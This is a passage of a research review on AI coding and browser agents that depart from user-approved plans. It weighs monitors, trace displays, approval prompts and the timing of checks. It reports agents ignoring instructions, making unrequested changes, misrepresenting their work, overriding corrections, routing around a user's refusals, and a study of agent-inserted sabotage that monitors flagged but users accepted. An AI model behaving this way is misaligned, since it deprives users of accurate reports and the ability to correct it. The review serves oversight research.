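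A model that reads the whole record can look for a wider range of problems, but it takes longer. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor at Meta that inspects the record at fixed intervals while the agent keeps working. In a 15-day trial, token use per session fell by 5.3%, which offsets at least some of the cost of monitoring. However, *Cadence* (2026) points out that a severe mistake may become unrecoverable before the inspection finishes. A product could limit this risk by making the agent wait for the monitor only before actions that are hard to undo, such as pushing code to a shared repository.

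### What the monitor doesn't know about the user

A separate monitor may evaluate the agent's work more fairly, but it has no more information than the agent about why the user approved a step.

The monitor can flag that a missing fetch might matter without being given the reason, since the plan contains the word "current". A product could also ask the user to mark the steps that must not change without permission. If the developer had marked the fetch, the monitor would interrupt when it was missing. Marking steps takes extra effort at approval, and users won't foresee every step that turns out to be important.

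### Monitors in use

None of the products discussed so far has a documented, separate monitor that compares the agent's work with the whole approved plan and tells the user about departures. The automatic reviewers in Claude Code and Codex check for risk, and the site list in Claude in Chrome covers only one part of the plan.

As an experiment, Sun and colleagues gave Codex a closer equivalent, an "adjustment review" that compares the work with the original plan to decide whether any change calls for further checks, disclosure or the user's approval. In one of five cases, Codex was comparing a search method with a saved baseline when a Windows permission error forced it to run the problems differently. The fallback reused one stream of random numbers across problems that should have had separate ones. Without the review, Codex mentioned the fallback but reported using the same configuration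 and seed. With the review, it found the difference, restored the separate streams, reran the experiment and told the user.

The review exposed the main problem in all five cases, but the researchers ran each case only once with the review and once without it. Codex also reviews its own work, so the design lacks the independence that is the main reason for having a monitor. A failed tool call can trigger an adjustment review, but no call fails in the schema job, so the review might depend on Codex identifying the swap as a material change.

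Meta's Wink, a separate monitor in everyday use, looks for departures from the user's instructions, not from an approved plan. In a sample of about 43,000 sessions, Nanda and colleagues found that agents failed to follow instructions in 16% and made unrequested changes in 6.6%. Wink sends its corrections to the agent, and the user doesn't see them. Sometimes a correction leads the agent to stop and ask the user, which the researchers consider justified but not ideal.

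The agent recovered in 88% of sessions with a single correction for this kind of drift, according to a model that judged the next 15 steps. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that this recovery doesn't establish that the whole task succeeded. If the correction works, the developer in the schema example gets a client built on the current schema and hardly needs a notice. But in 37% of the failed recoveries that the researchers examined, across all types of misbehaviour, the agent had ignored the correction, which leaves the user with neither the fix nor a warning.

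## Whether users notice changes that do not stop the work

An updated task list or completion summary protects users only if they read and understand it. In the schema example, a developer who sees "Load schema" ticked off has to remember that the approved step was to fetch the current schema, realise that the difference could break the client, and then act.

Researchers have mostly studied the related problem of whether people find errors in an agent's work. An error is wrong whatever the plan said, but a departure may be harmless, and users have to compare the work with the plan to detect it. The main experiments didn't plant departures from a plan that participants had approved, so their results apply to departures only by analogy.

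### How closely people follow an agent

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom used coding agents every day. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. Many put real effort into drafting a plan with the agent, then treated that plan as a faithful account of the work when they reviewed the result. One developer, who looked only at the plan and the outcome, said, "I don't care what it does in between."

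Someone with this habit would struggle to notice a departure, because the approved text still describes the step that the agent dropped. The developers also took passing tests as proof that code was correct and skimmed the agent's own account of its changes, but neither shortcut would help in the schema job. However, 12 of the 17 worked for one company, and they tended to give agents small tasks that hardly needed watching.

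Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) observed the same loss of attention directly, but in only four engineers, in *I'm Not Reading All of That*. Each engineer used Cline, a coding agent with separate modes for planning and acting, to write a script that copied data between Excel files. All four concentrated during planning, and three read the plan closely. Once Cline began to work, two looked away from the screen until it had results or a question. They all judged the finished job mainly by the Excel file and paid little attention to the code. In a survey immediately afterwards, none could say how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first one did.

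The researchers didn't arrange for Cline to depart from a plan, and a user who forgot the number of functions might still have noticed if it had. But attention was highest before approval and fell afterwards, which is when departures happen.

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave 16 developers a dashboard for supervising several coding agents at once. With the dashboard, developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate than without it, spent less effort tracking the agents and found it clearer when to step in. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent. The dashboard draws attention to sessions that need something from the user. An agent that carries on with the old schema needs nothing from the user, so its session would presumably look normal.

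### Errors missed in the standard trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on displays. It reports three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm, using Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype with the editable plan. Magentic-UI's standard trace lists the agent's steps and actions, with summaries and screenshots.

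In the first study, participants ran three jobs at the same time and could edit the plans, watch the browser and intervene. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the results were:

| Job | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online cart | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Compare annual passes with daily tickets at an aquarium | 12 | 10 |

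The aquarium job contains the closest parallel to the old schema. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate, much as the schema agent carried on with a plausible substitute for an input it lacked. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The researchers scored the answers, not whether the agent had kept to the plan.

The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed the assumption. Magentic-UI had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

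Reading the trace did not always lead participants to notice a problem or act on it. One participant read that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, though the cart held two. Another saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, said this rather defeated the point, and trusted the result anyway.

Participants liked it when the agent adapted its plan to a problem, but three asked for a clearer view of what had changed since the previous plan. The researchers didn't go on to test such a view, or plan diff.

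### Three shorter displays

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries of the trace. The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions as linked boxes. The Citation display gave a short written justification, with phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The Specification listed requirements a correct answer had to meet, then assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family buying a museum membership didn't want to bring guests.

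Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, looked at finished tasks and decided whether the agent's answer was correct. They could also say they had too little information to tell, and the researchers counted that response as correct for some tasks.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
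| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The percentages in the first column correspond to 9, 12 and 15 judgements out of 23, which are too few to be decisive. Each display also had its own three tasks, so the Specification may have had easier ones. People spent over two minutes longer on each task with the Specification than with the other displays, and the extra time might have helped them regardless of what was on the screen.

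The participants' explanations make the ranking more believable. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this judgement because it shows little besides the process. For the schema job, it would show the agent reading the code, loading a schema, editing the client and running the tests. Each step is sensible, but the agent loaded the wrong schema. A Specification could state the doubtful assumption in a line such as "Assumes the schema in the repository is current".

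Participants found the Specification disconnected from the work. While using the Specification, they went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times with the Flowchart and twice with the Citation display. When eight of them ranked the displays by how well each would help them check an answer, the full trace came first and the Specification second.

### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

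The final interface combined the Specification with the full trace. It marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the agent had contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the matching text and screenshots.

Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. Participants could use a web browser freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per task.

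Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a slight correction for small samples. The sign shows the direction of the difference. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Standard trace | New interface | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
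| Time taken when the user found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Judgements that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when the user missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

On average, participants who found an error did so 41 seconds sooner with the new interface. If the times follow a bell curve, a *g* of −0.65 means that the average successful check with the new interface was faster than about 74% of those with the standard trace. The interval includes zero, so there may be no true saving. Across all tasks, including those where nobody found an error, the saving was 12 seconds.

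Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface, compared with 35 of 48 with the standard trace. The published averages imply that the new interface did not help them catch more wrong answers, since they caught 13 of 24 with either one. The two extra correct judgements came from right answers that people using the standard trace had rejected.

The confidence result is more worrying. Again assuming a bell curve, a *g* of 0.85 means that the average error missed with the new interface came with more confidence than about 80% of those missed with the standard trace. This result rests on only 11 missed errors per interface, and its confidence interval barely excludes zero, but other figures from the study support it. With the standard trace, participants were much more confident when they accepted a right answer (5.05) than when they accepted a wrong one (3.64). With the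 new interface, they were about equally confident in both cases (4.71 and 4.82), so their confidence no longer indicated whether the answer was right.

The ticks may be partly responsible, and the researchers suggest that seeing them might have raised confidence. They prepared the annotations by hand and followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the trace falsely described as met got a green tick. In the schema job, a false green tick beside "Uses the provider's current schema" would be worse than no checklist.

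These results also affect the earlier rule of thumb, pL > c. Let q be the chance that a user who isn't asked notices a bad change in the display early enough to avoid the loss. Asking is then worthwhile when p(1 − q)L > c. With the earlier figures for the old schema (p of one in ten and L of two hours) and a q of 13/24, as in the final study, not asking still wastes 5.5 minutes on average, much longer than a short answer takes. In everyday work q is probably lower, because these participants had nothing to do except look for errors and knew there might be some.

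### Checks that don't expose the fault

People can also check an agent's work and still miss its defects. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a silent defect and one with a blatant defect. The solution with the silent defect passed the checks supplied with the task but broke a requirement in the written brief. The one with the blatant defect failed those checks, and a comment explained the problem. The researchers had warned everyone that passing the checks didn't guarantee a correct solution.

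The silent defects resemble the schema job because the tests pass even though the code doesn't do something the user asked for. The difference is that participants had a list of requirements for the code, not an approved plan for the agent's work.

The researchers followed 71 attempts at tasks with silent defects to see where the checking broke down:

| Stage reached | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
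| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28, or 39%. The largest drop was from cases where participants checked something to cases where they checked something relevant. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero.

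The equivalent in the schema job is to compare the repository's schema with the one on the provider's site. A developer who doesn't know about the swap has little reason to make that comparison and would more likely rerun the tests.

Participants who missed a defect seldom suspected it. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was nearly as high after a miss as after a success. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes when participants caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, though these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

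Participants readily identified the blatant defects. A notice that looks like a failure evidently gets attention, but in this experiment participants also couldn't continue until the checks passed. The blatant condition was therefore closer to re-confirmation than to a message in a task list, and the design can't separate the effect of seeing the failure from the effect of having to deal with it.

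The extra alertness may not last. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a blatant one, but 1 of 11 when one correct solution came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. If the pattern holds, a warning about one departure would do little to help the user notice another an hour later.

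Feedback on past mistakes might help more. After the first round, participants learned how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they resolved then rose from 28% to 51%. They did not do extra checks more often, but their checks more often led them to recognise the defect. Some of the improvement may have come from practice.

### Seeing a problem and correcting it

Noticing a change helps only if the user then acts on it. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four strategies for supervising an agent on live websites, in a study with 48 participants. They described each strategy by how the user delegated the work and how closely the user stayed engaged with it.

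Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, so people encountered them less often. Once a problematic action was visible, those strategies did not improve people's success at correcting it as strongly or as reliably. Participants did not rate any one strategy best on every measure.

This supports asking for approval of a plan, because much of the benefit came from preventing trouble. It gives less support to the idea that users will correct problems by watching the plan change. Participants' accounts suggested that, besides having a control such as a stop button, they needed to recognise when their judgement was required while the agent was working. A step such as "Load schema" doesn't look like it requires their judgement. However, Chen and colleagues studied problematic actions in general, which can include actions that are in the plan.

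Explicit warnings don't guarantee action either. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage inserted by a coding agent. Even when a monitor warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code, and some said they hadn't given the alerts much thought. Sabotage with a plausible cover story is harder to spot than an honest shortcut, but the result is a problem for any design that relies on a monitor to post a notice while the work continues. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) reports a survey in which people rated the failures they expected to be hardest to notice as the most serious, so the stakes may also be highest where notices are most needed.

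### What a display should show

The experiments moderately support stating requirements and assumptions instead of only listing steps. The Specification did best in the comparison of summaries, and the interface built on it probably saved time, but it didn't help people catch more errors in the controlled test. Product teams that adopt this kind of display should expect quicker reviews, but there is no good evidence yet that review quality will improve.

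Software should tick an item only when the execution log or a test confirms it, and mark everything else as unchecked. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend a similar approach for planned steps. The evidence for this is indirect, because nobody has tested the final interface without its ticks or with ticks taken from a log. But the study does show how a checklist based on the agent's own account can go wrong.

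A display should also report what the agent did not do. Participants in the comparison of summaries wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find, and one ranked the Specification first because it included this. A plan diff could show a dropped fetch, unlike a list of completed steps, but the only evidence for plan diffs is that three people asked for them.

Because so many people checked the wrong thing, Dissanayake and colleagues propose that notices in future systems also name the check that would settle the matter, though they did not test this. Such a notice could read, "I used the schema in the repository and haven't compared it with the provider's. Check that the version numbers match." The developer would then not have to work out what to check, which is where most of the failed attempts went wrong. The agent or a monitor would still have to recognise that the schema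 matters.

Where the notice appears probably matters as much as its wording. Participants paid attention to the blatant defects at a point where they had to act before they could continue. A product could do something similar without halting the agent by placing the notice at the top of the screen where the developer accepts the finished code. Even this may not be enough when missing a change would have serious consequences. With the best display in any of these studies, people still misjudged about a third of the wrong answers, even though they had been asked to look for them.

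## What interruptions cost and when they save time

People often overlook changes that are on the screen, so a product may have to stop the agent to get their attention. Each stop gives users a chance to catch a mistake before later work builds on it. But too many stops lead to approval fatigue, and users then click through important prompts as quickly as the rest.

The earlier rule of thumb, pL > c, doesn't determine how often to ask, because it treats each question separately. The loss from a late discovery, L, depends on when the next check comes, and how carefully a user answers may depend on how many questions came before.

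### How people deal with an agent's mistakes

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) begins with a study of eight people supervising three existing agents on tasks such as booking travel and copying invoices into a spreadsheet. Participants checked every step of the first task, but only the result of the other four. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Six said they were still unsure when to look, even though they could take control at any time.

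When a result was wrong, participants usually went through the same four stages:

1. Confirm: compare the final screen with what they had wanted.
2. Diagnose: go back through the record from the beginning to find the first faulty step.
3. Correct: tell the agent what to do instead.
4. Redo: wait while the agent repeats the work from that step onwards.

Participants confirmed the result in all 40 trials, went on to diagnosis in 35 and made a correction in 33. In five trials they missed an error. Three of those were in the cooking game Overcooked, where participants saw that the result was wrong but passed over the original mistake because they expected the agent to fix it later.

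### A model for timing the checks

Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that places checks so as to minimise the expected time needed to finish a task correctly. Suppose the user has verified the work up to step *i* and the next check comes after step *j*. In slightly shortened notation, the expected time from there to the end of the task is:

T(i, j) = c_j + P(i, j) · V(j) + Σ F(i, m) · [D(i, m) + e_m + R(m, j) + V(m − 1)]

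The sum covers every step *m*, from *i* + 1 to *j*, at which the first error could have occurred. The other symbols are:

- c_j is the time the user takes to confirm the state of the work after step *j*.
- P(i, j) is the probability that steps *i* + 1 to *j* are all correct, which is the product of their success rates.
- V(j) is the expected time from step *j* to the end with the best choice of next check. It is the smallest value of T(j, k) for any later step *k*, or zero once the user has confirmed the last step.
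- F(i, m) is the probability that the first error is at step *m*. It is the product of the success rates of the steps before *m*, back to *i* + 1, and the failure rate of step *m*.
- D(i, m) is the time the user takes to inspect steps *i* + 1 to *m* one by one.
- e_m is the time the user takes to explain the correction.
- R(m, j) is the time the agent takes to redo steps *m* to *j*.
- V(m − 1) is the expected time from the last correct step to the end, because the repeated work can fail again.

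In the schema example, suppose the developer has verified step 1 and doesn't check the work again until after step 4. If the agent was wrong to use the old schema at step 2, the developer inspects that step, explains the problem and waits for the agent to redo steps 2 through 4.

The software finds the best schedule by working backwards from the last step, which always has a check. For each possible starting point, it picks the next check that gives the lowest expected time.

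The model assumes that one error makes all the later work wrong, and that a user who checks the work can always tell whether it is correct. The second assumption is optimistic, because some participants in the researchers' own first study failed to identify errors, as did many in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiments. When users often miss errors, checking saves less time than the model predicts.

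### How the cost of a check sets the spacing

If an agent has a 5% chance of making an error at each step, a 20-step run is free of errors 36% of the time (0.95²⁰) and a five-step stretch 77% of the time (0.95⁵). A user who checks only at the end of the 20 steps will find something wrong in nearly two runs out of three, and the error may be as far back as step 1.

If the only check came at the end of the 20 steps, the agent would have to redo an average of 7.8 steps after its first attempt. With a check after every five steps, it would redo 2.8, and the user would inspect about three fewer steps while looking for faults. Zhou and colleagues assume in one simulation that redoing a step takes 10 seconds and inspecting one takes three. At those rates, the three extra checks save about 59 seconds in total, so they are worthwhile if each takes less than about 20 seconds.

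When the failure rate is low, the best number of steps between checks in a long run is roughly √(2c / f(d + r)), where *c* is the time per check, *f* the failure rate per step, *d* the time to inspect a step and *r* the time to redo one. With the same timings and a 10-second check, the best interval is about five steps. If a check takes 40 seconds, perhaps because the user has to leave other work and remember what the task was, the interval doubles to about ten steps.

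The reliability of each step matters just as much. In a simulated 16-step task, the model put a check after nearly every step when each step succeeded 70% of the time or less. At 99%, it kept only the check at the end. In another simulation, which had four error-prone steps in the middle of more reliable ones, the model concentrated its checks around those four.

### What the study of 48 people found

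To test the model, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played Overcooked. The simulation let the researchers control the agent's speed and mistakes. Participants did each kind of task twice, once with checks where the model placed them and once with a single check at the end. Both versions contained an error at the same point.

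The intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds. They saved about 29% when the agent went wrong early and 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5% when it went wrong late. People spent more time confirming in total, though each confirmation took 38% less time because it covered fewer steps. They spent 17% less time on diagnosis and 22% less on redoing work.

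Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow. This is good evidence against leaving all checks to the end, at least when the agent makes a mistake.

But every run in the timed comparison contained a mistake. At the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would contain no mistakes, and extra checks on those runs only take up time. The average saving in ordinary use would therefore be smaller than 13.54%. Agents have also become more reliable since the researchers chose those rates, and under their model, more reliable agents need fewer checks.

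Participants also had nothing else to do while the agent worked, so the study doesn't measure how interruptions disrupt other work. Nobody had to confirm every step, so the comparison can't show how people cope with too many checks. The study covered that case only by simulation, with checks at random steps. In the simulation, very few checks led to long repairs, and very many took up time themselves. The model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best random one, which suggests that the number of checks matters more than their exact positions.

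### When a departure triggers the check

A scheduled check is useful because the software cannot detect whether anything has gone wrong. When execution departs from the approved plan, the software can prompt the user about that specific departure, which changes most of the terms in the formula.

The agent names the changed step in its question, so the user has little to diagnose. If the agent asks before acting, there is also nothing to redo. The developer could refuse the old schema before the agent had edited any files. The number of interruptions then depends on the number of departures, not the length of the job, so a 20-step run that keeps to its plan would have none before the final check. As in the earlier rule of thumb, whether to ask would depend on how likely the user is to refuse this particular change, not on the agent's general error rate.

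These advantages follow from the model, but Zhou and colleagues did not test such a trigger. When a plan is revised, their software recalculates the remaining checks instead of asking about the revision.

A departure trigger would also miss mistakes in steps that appear to follow the plan. In one of the trials with eight people, the agent's activity list showed a click on July 4 as the start date for a hotel booking, but the screenshot showed July 9. Mismatches like this were the most common kind of error. A product would therefore still need a check at the end or before an action that is hard to undo.

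The trigger for an interruption can raise false alarms or miss real problems, and reducing one error can increase the other. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode shows this trade-off, although it looks for dangerous actions rather than departures from a plan. According to Anthropic, its fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones in a set of 52 real cases. Adding a slower second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In a session of 59 actions, the median in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, the first stage alone would raise about five false alarms, while the two stages together would raise about one every four sessions. A product that asks about departures would have to make a similar choice between needless questions and missed changes.

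### Evidence for approval fatigue

The timing model gives the fiftieth check the same value as the first. The most direct evidence against this comes from Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, in which people refused about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Testers with long sessions may have differed from the others, but the drop is large.

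But fatigue explains only part of the problem. Even early in a session, the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users would. Still, the figures suggest that even a product with very few prompts can't rely on people to read them.

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic published earlier in 2026. This is weaker evidence, because most of the commands were probably safe and a careful reader would approve those too. Users' settings are more revealing. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

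*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) also found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompts didn't make the consequences clear. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. A question about a changed plan could be just as uninformative if it only showed the next command.

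If a reviewer's attention does run out, a product that asks about everything can be less safe than one that asks selectively. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this with 125 actions by a coding agent. The simulated reviewer was perfectly reliable up to a set number of reviews, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each additional review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the best policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent.

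That result follows from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than fitted to human data. Anthropic's testers did tire, but they started far below perfect reliability. The simulation shows how a middle rate of asking could be best, but a product team can't use it to find that rate.

### Fewer prompts did not mean better answers

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people make better decisions when they receive fewer prompts. In the experiment, 113 people with no professional software background supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and errands. The user's tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven, such as adding travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks. They resemble what this report calls added steps, although participants had not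 approved a plan.

One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

| Who decided when to ask | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Time spent on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
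| Nobody: every action needed approval | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The user, through rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

The first two groups are the clearest to compare because both received prompts for all seven unrequested actions. The model removed eight other prompts for the second group, but those participants didn't refuse more of the seven actions. A session with 18 prompts may be too short for fatigue to develop, so this result doesn't contradict the decline in Anthropic's test. It suggests that removing a few routine prompts isn't enough to make people more careful with the rest.

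The rules protected people least, mainly because 81% of the rules were set to "ask". When the software asked about an unrequested action, participants approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. Yan recruited extra people for the rules group after the random assignment, and only the difference from the first group remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Even so, the result is a warning for products that let users mark steps as "ask me first", because users still need to consider the question carefully when it comes.

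People's answers also varied widely by action. In the group that saw every prompt, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. A product that asked about every added step would get many routine approvals and a few firm refusals, so the kind of step matters more than the fact that it was added.

### How experienced users supervise Claude Code

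People who stop approving each action may still supervise the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

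Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. In its account, new users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something needs correcting. This is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions may have worked differently from other users from the start. The figures also count only interruptions, so they leave out changes that users failed to notice.

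In a sample of interruptions that Claude itself classified, users most often stopped it to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%). The developer who knows that the provider changed its service last week might interrupt for this reason, but only after seeing that the agent had chosen the old schema. When Claude stopped on its own, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. A question about the old schema would offer a choice between approaches, and users may take it more seriously than another request to run a command, since they reject far more plans than permission requests.

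### How developers decide on permission requests

Developers' own accounts help explain these figures. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, and the true share is probably higher.

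Interviewees blamed repetition and deadlines. One said that careful review defeats the point of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. In separate interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues heard that people sometimes keep prompting and approving without thinking about the content, and may not notice at the time. A user's sense of being in control is therefore a poor measure of whether approval prompts work.

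But users looked more closely at some requests than others. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they did so for requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% when a request was unexpected. Two-thirds were less likely to grant a request that didn't match the task. A prompt about a departure could therefore get more scrutiny if it made the mismatch obvious, for instance by putting "Approved: fetch the current schema" directly above "Proposed: use the old copy", instead of showing only a file name and looking like every other prompt.

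A refusal can also be ambiguous. After one interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, the agent stopped asking but carried on with the work, apparently by another route. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach, and keeping limits in place when an agent changes its plan. In the schema job, the developer should be able to choose between "don't use this file" and "don't use any copy of the schema except the provider's". After the first answer, the agent might use another old copy.

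### Four kinds of notice

An agent product could tell the user about a departure from the plan by stopping work to ask a question, posting a notice with a time limit, collecting several changes into a digest, or putting a passive mark, such as a coloured label, beside the changed step. These methods differ most in what happens when the user doesn't respond.

| Notice | Cost to the user | If the user ignores it | Basis for the comparison |
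|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking prompt | An interruption for each question, plus any delay to the work | The agent waits | Tested: checks during the work against one at the end, and prompts for every action against prompts for some |
| Notice with a time limit | A quick decision before the deadline | The agent goes ahead or waits, depending on the default | Reasoning |
| Batched digest | One interruption for several changes | The changes stand, and later work builds on them | Reasoning, with indirect support from the test of a single check at the end |
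| Passive mark | None until the user looks | The user knows no more than after a silent change | Reasoning |

The blocking prompt is the safest notice when nobody answers, but it leaves the work idle. It is also the notice most likely to cause approval fatigue, because clicking "approve" is the quickest way to get the agent moving again.

A time limit avoids the wait only if the agent goes ahead when the limit expires, which treats silence as consent. In the earlier calculation, not asking about the old schema wasted an average of 12 minutes. If the developer saw half of such notices in time and always answered correctly, the average loss would still be six minutes. Going ahead without an answer may be acceptable for a change that is easy to reverse, but not for sending an email. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises designers to have the agent pause if the user doesn't respond,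 and to make clear that it will. Cursor's agents instead went ahead without the answers they had asked for when their questions timed out.

A digest saves the user from returning to the job for each change. Suppose an agent makes six small changes, and the user needs a minute to recall the job and 20 seconds to judge each change. Six separate prompts would take eight minutes, and one digest would take three. The saving disappears if the first change was a mistake and the agent has built the other five on it. Zhou and colleagues found that waiting until the end added the most time when errors occurred early. A digest therefore suits changes that don't depend on one another, and it should arrive before any action that the user can't undo.

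Software can passively mark every departure it detects, because a mark requires no response from the user. *Calm Agent* (2026) describes a design for people who are mainly occupied with something else, in which they see the same view of the task whether they check on the agent or respond to its request. A mark would work well in that view, since a developer who opened it to answer one question would also see the other changes. If the mark is the only signal, users may not notice it, just as they may not notice an updated task list.

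## What users report about unannounced changes of plan

A user who complains about an unannounced change may object to the change itself, to the lack of notice, or only to a bad result. If the change is the problem, the agent should keep closer to the plan or ask first. If the lack of notice is the problem, a notice may be enough. If users care only about results, the agent can adapt freely as long as its work is good. Complaints seldom separate these objections, because people tend to complain when several things have gone wrong at once.

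### Complaints on Reddit

*Babysitting AI Agents*, by researchers at Microsoft and Georgia Tech, draws on 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. The researchers looked for "delegation failures", in which an agent carries out a task in a way its user did not expect. These could include tasks that succeeded, but not complaints that the model wasn't good enough at coding.

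The researchers sorted the failures into 23 categories in seven groups, whose names give the taxonomy its name, MANDATE. They drafted the categories by reading posts, then used a language model to label the whole collection. It found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. Compared with the labels two people gave to 95 of the posts, the model's labels were usually correct (average precision of 0.95), but it missed about a third of the failures (average recall of 0.66).

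These categories bear most closely on changes of plan:

| Category | What the agent does | Reports | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction violation | Ignores an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Execution deviation | Departs from the expected course or an agreed plan | 763 | 11.5% |
| Execution misrepresentation | Gives a false account of what it did | 679 | 10.3% |
| Unsanctioned scope expansion | Does work outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
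| Under-escalation | Takes a consequential action without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Over-escalation | Asks when it should have gone ahead | 81 | 1.2% |
| Environment adaptation failure | Keeps to a plan that events have overtaken | 35 | 0.5% |

Execution deviation is the category closest to a departure from an approved plan. The researchers paraphrase one post as "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." But the category also includes steps that a user expected and never saw in a plan, and it excludes some added steps, which would fall under scope expansion. The true share of departures from approved plans could therefore be higher or lower than 11.5%.

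Reports of execution deviation outnumber reports of needless questions by more than nine to one. This ratio alone doesn't show that agents should ask more often, because it probably reflects how much each failure annoys people as well as how often it happens. A needless question wastes a few seconds, and few people would write a post about it. In a survey for the same paper, participants rated the seriousness of over-escalation at only 1.93 out of 5 on average.

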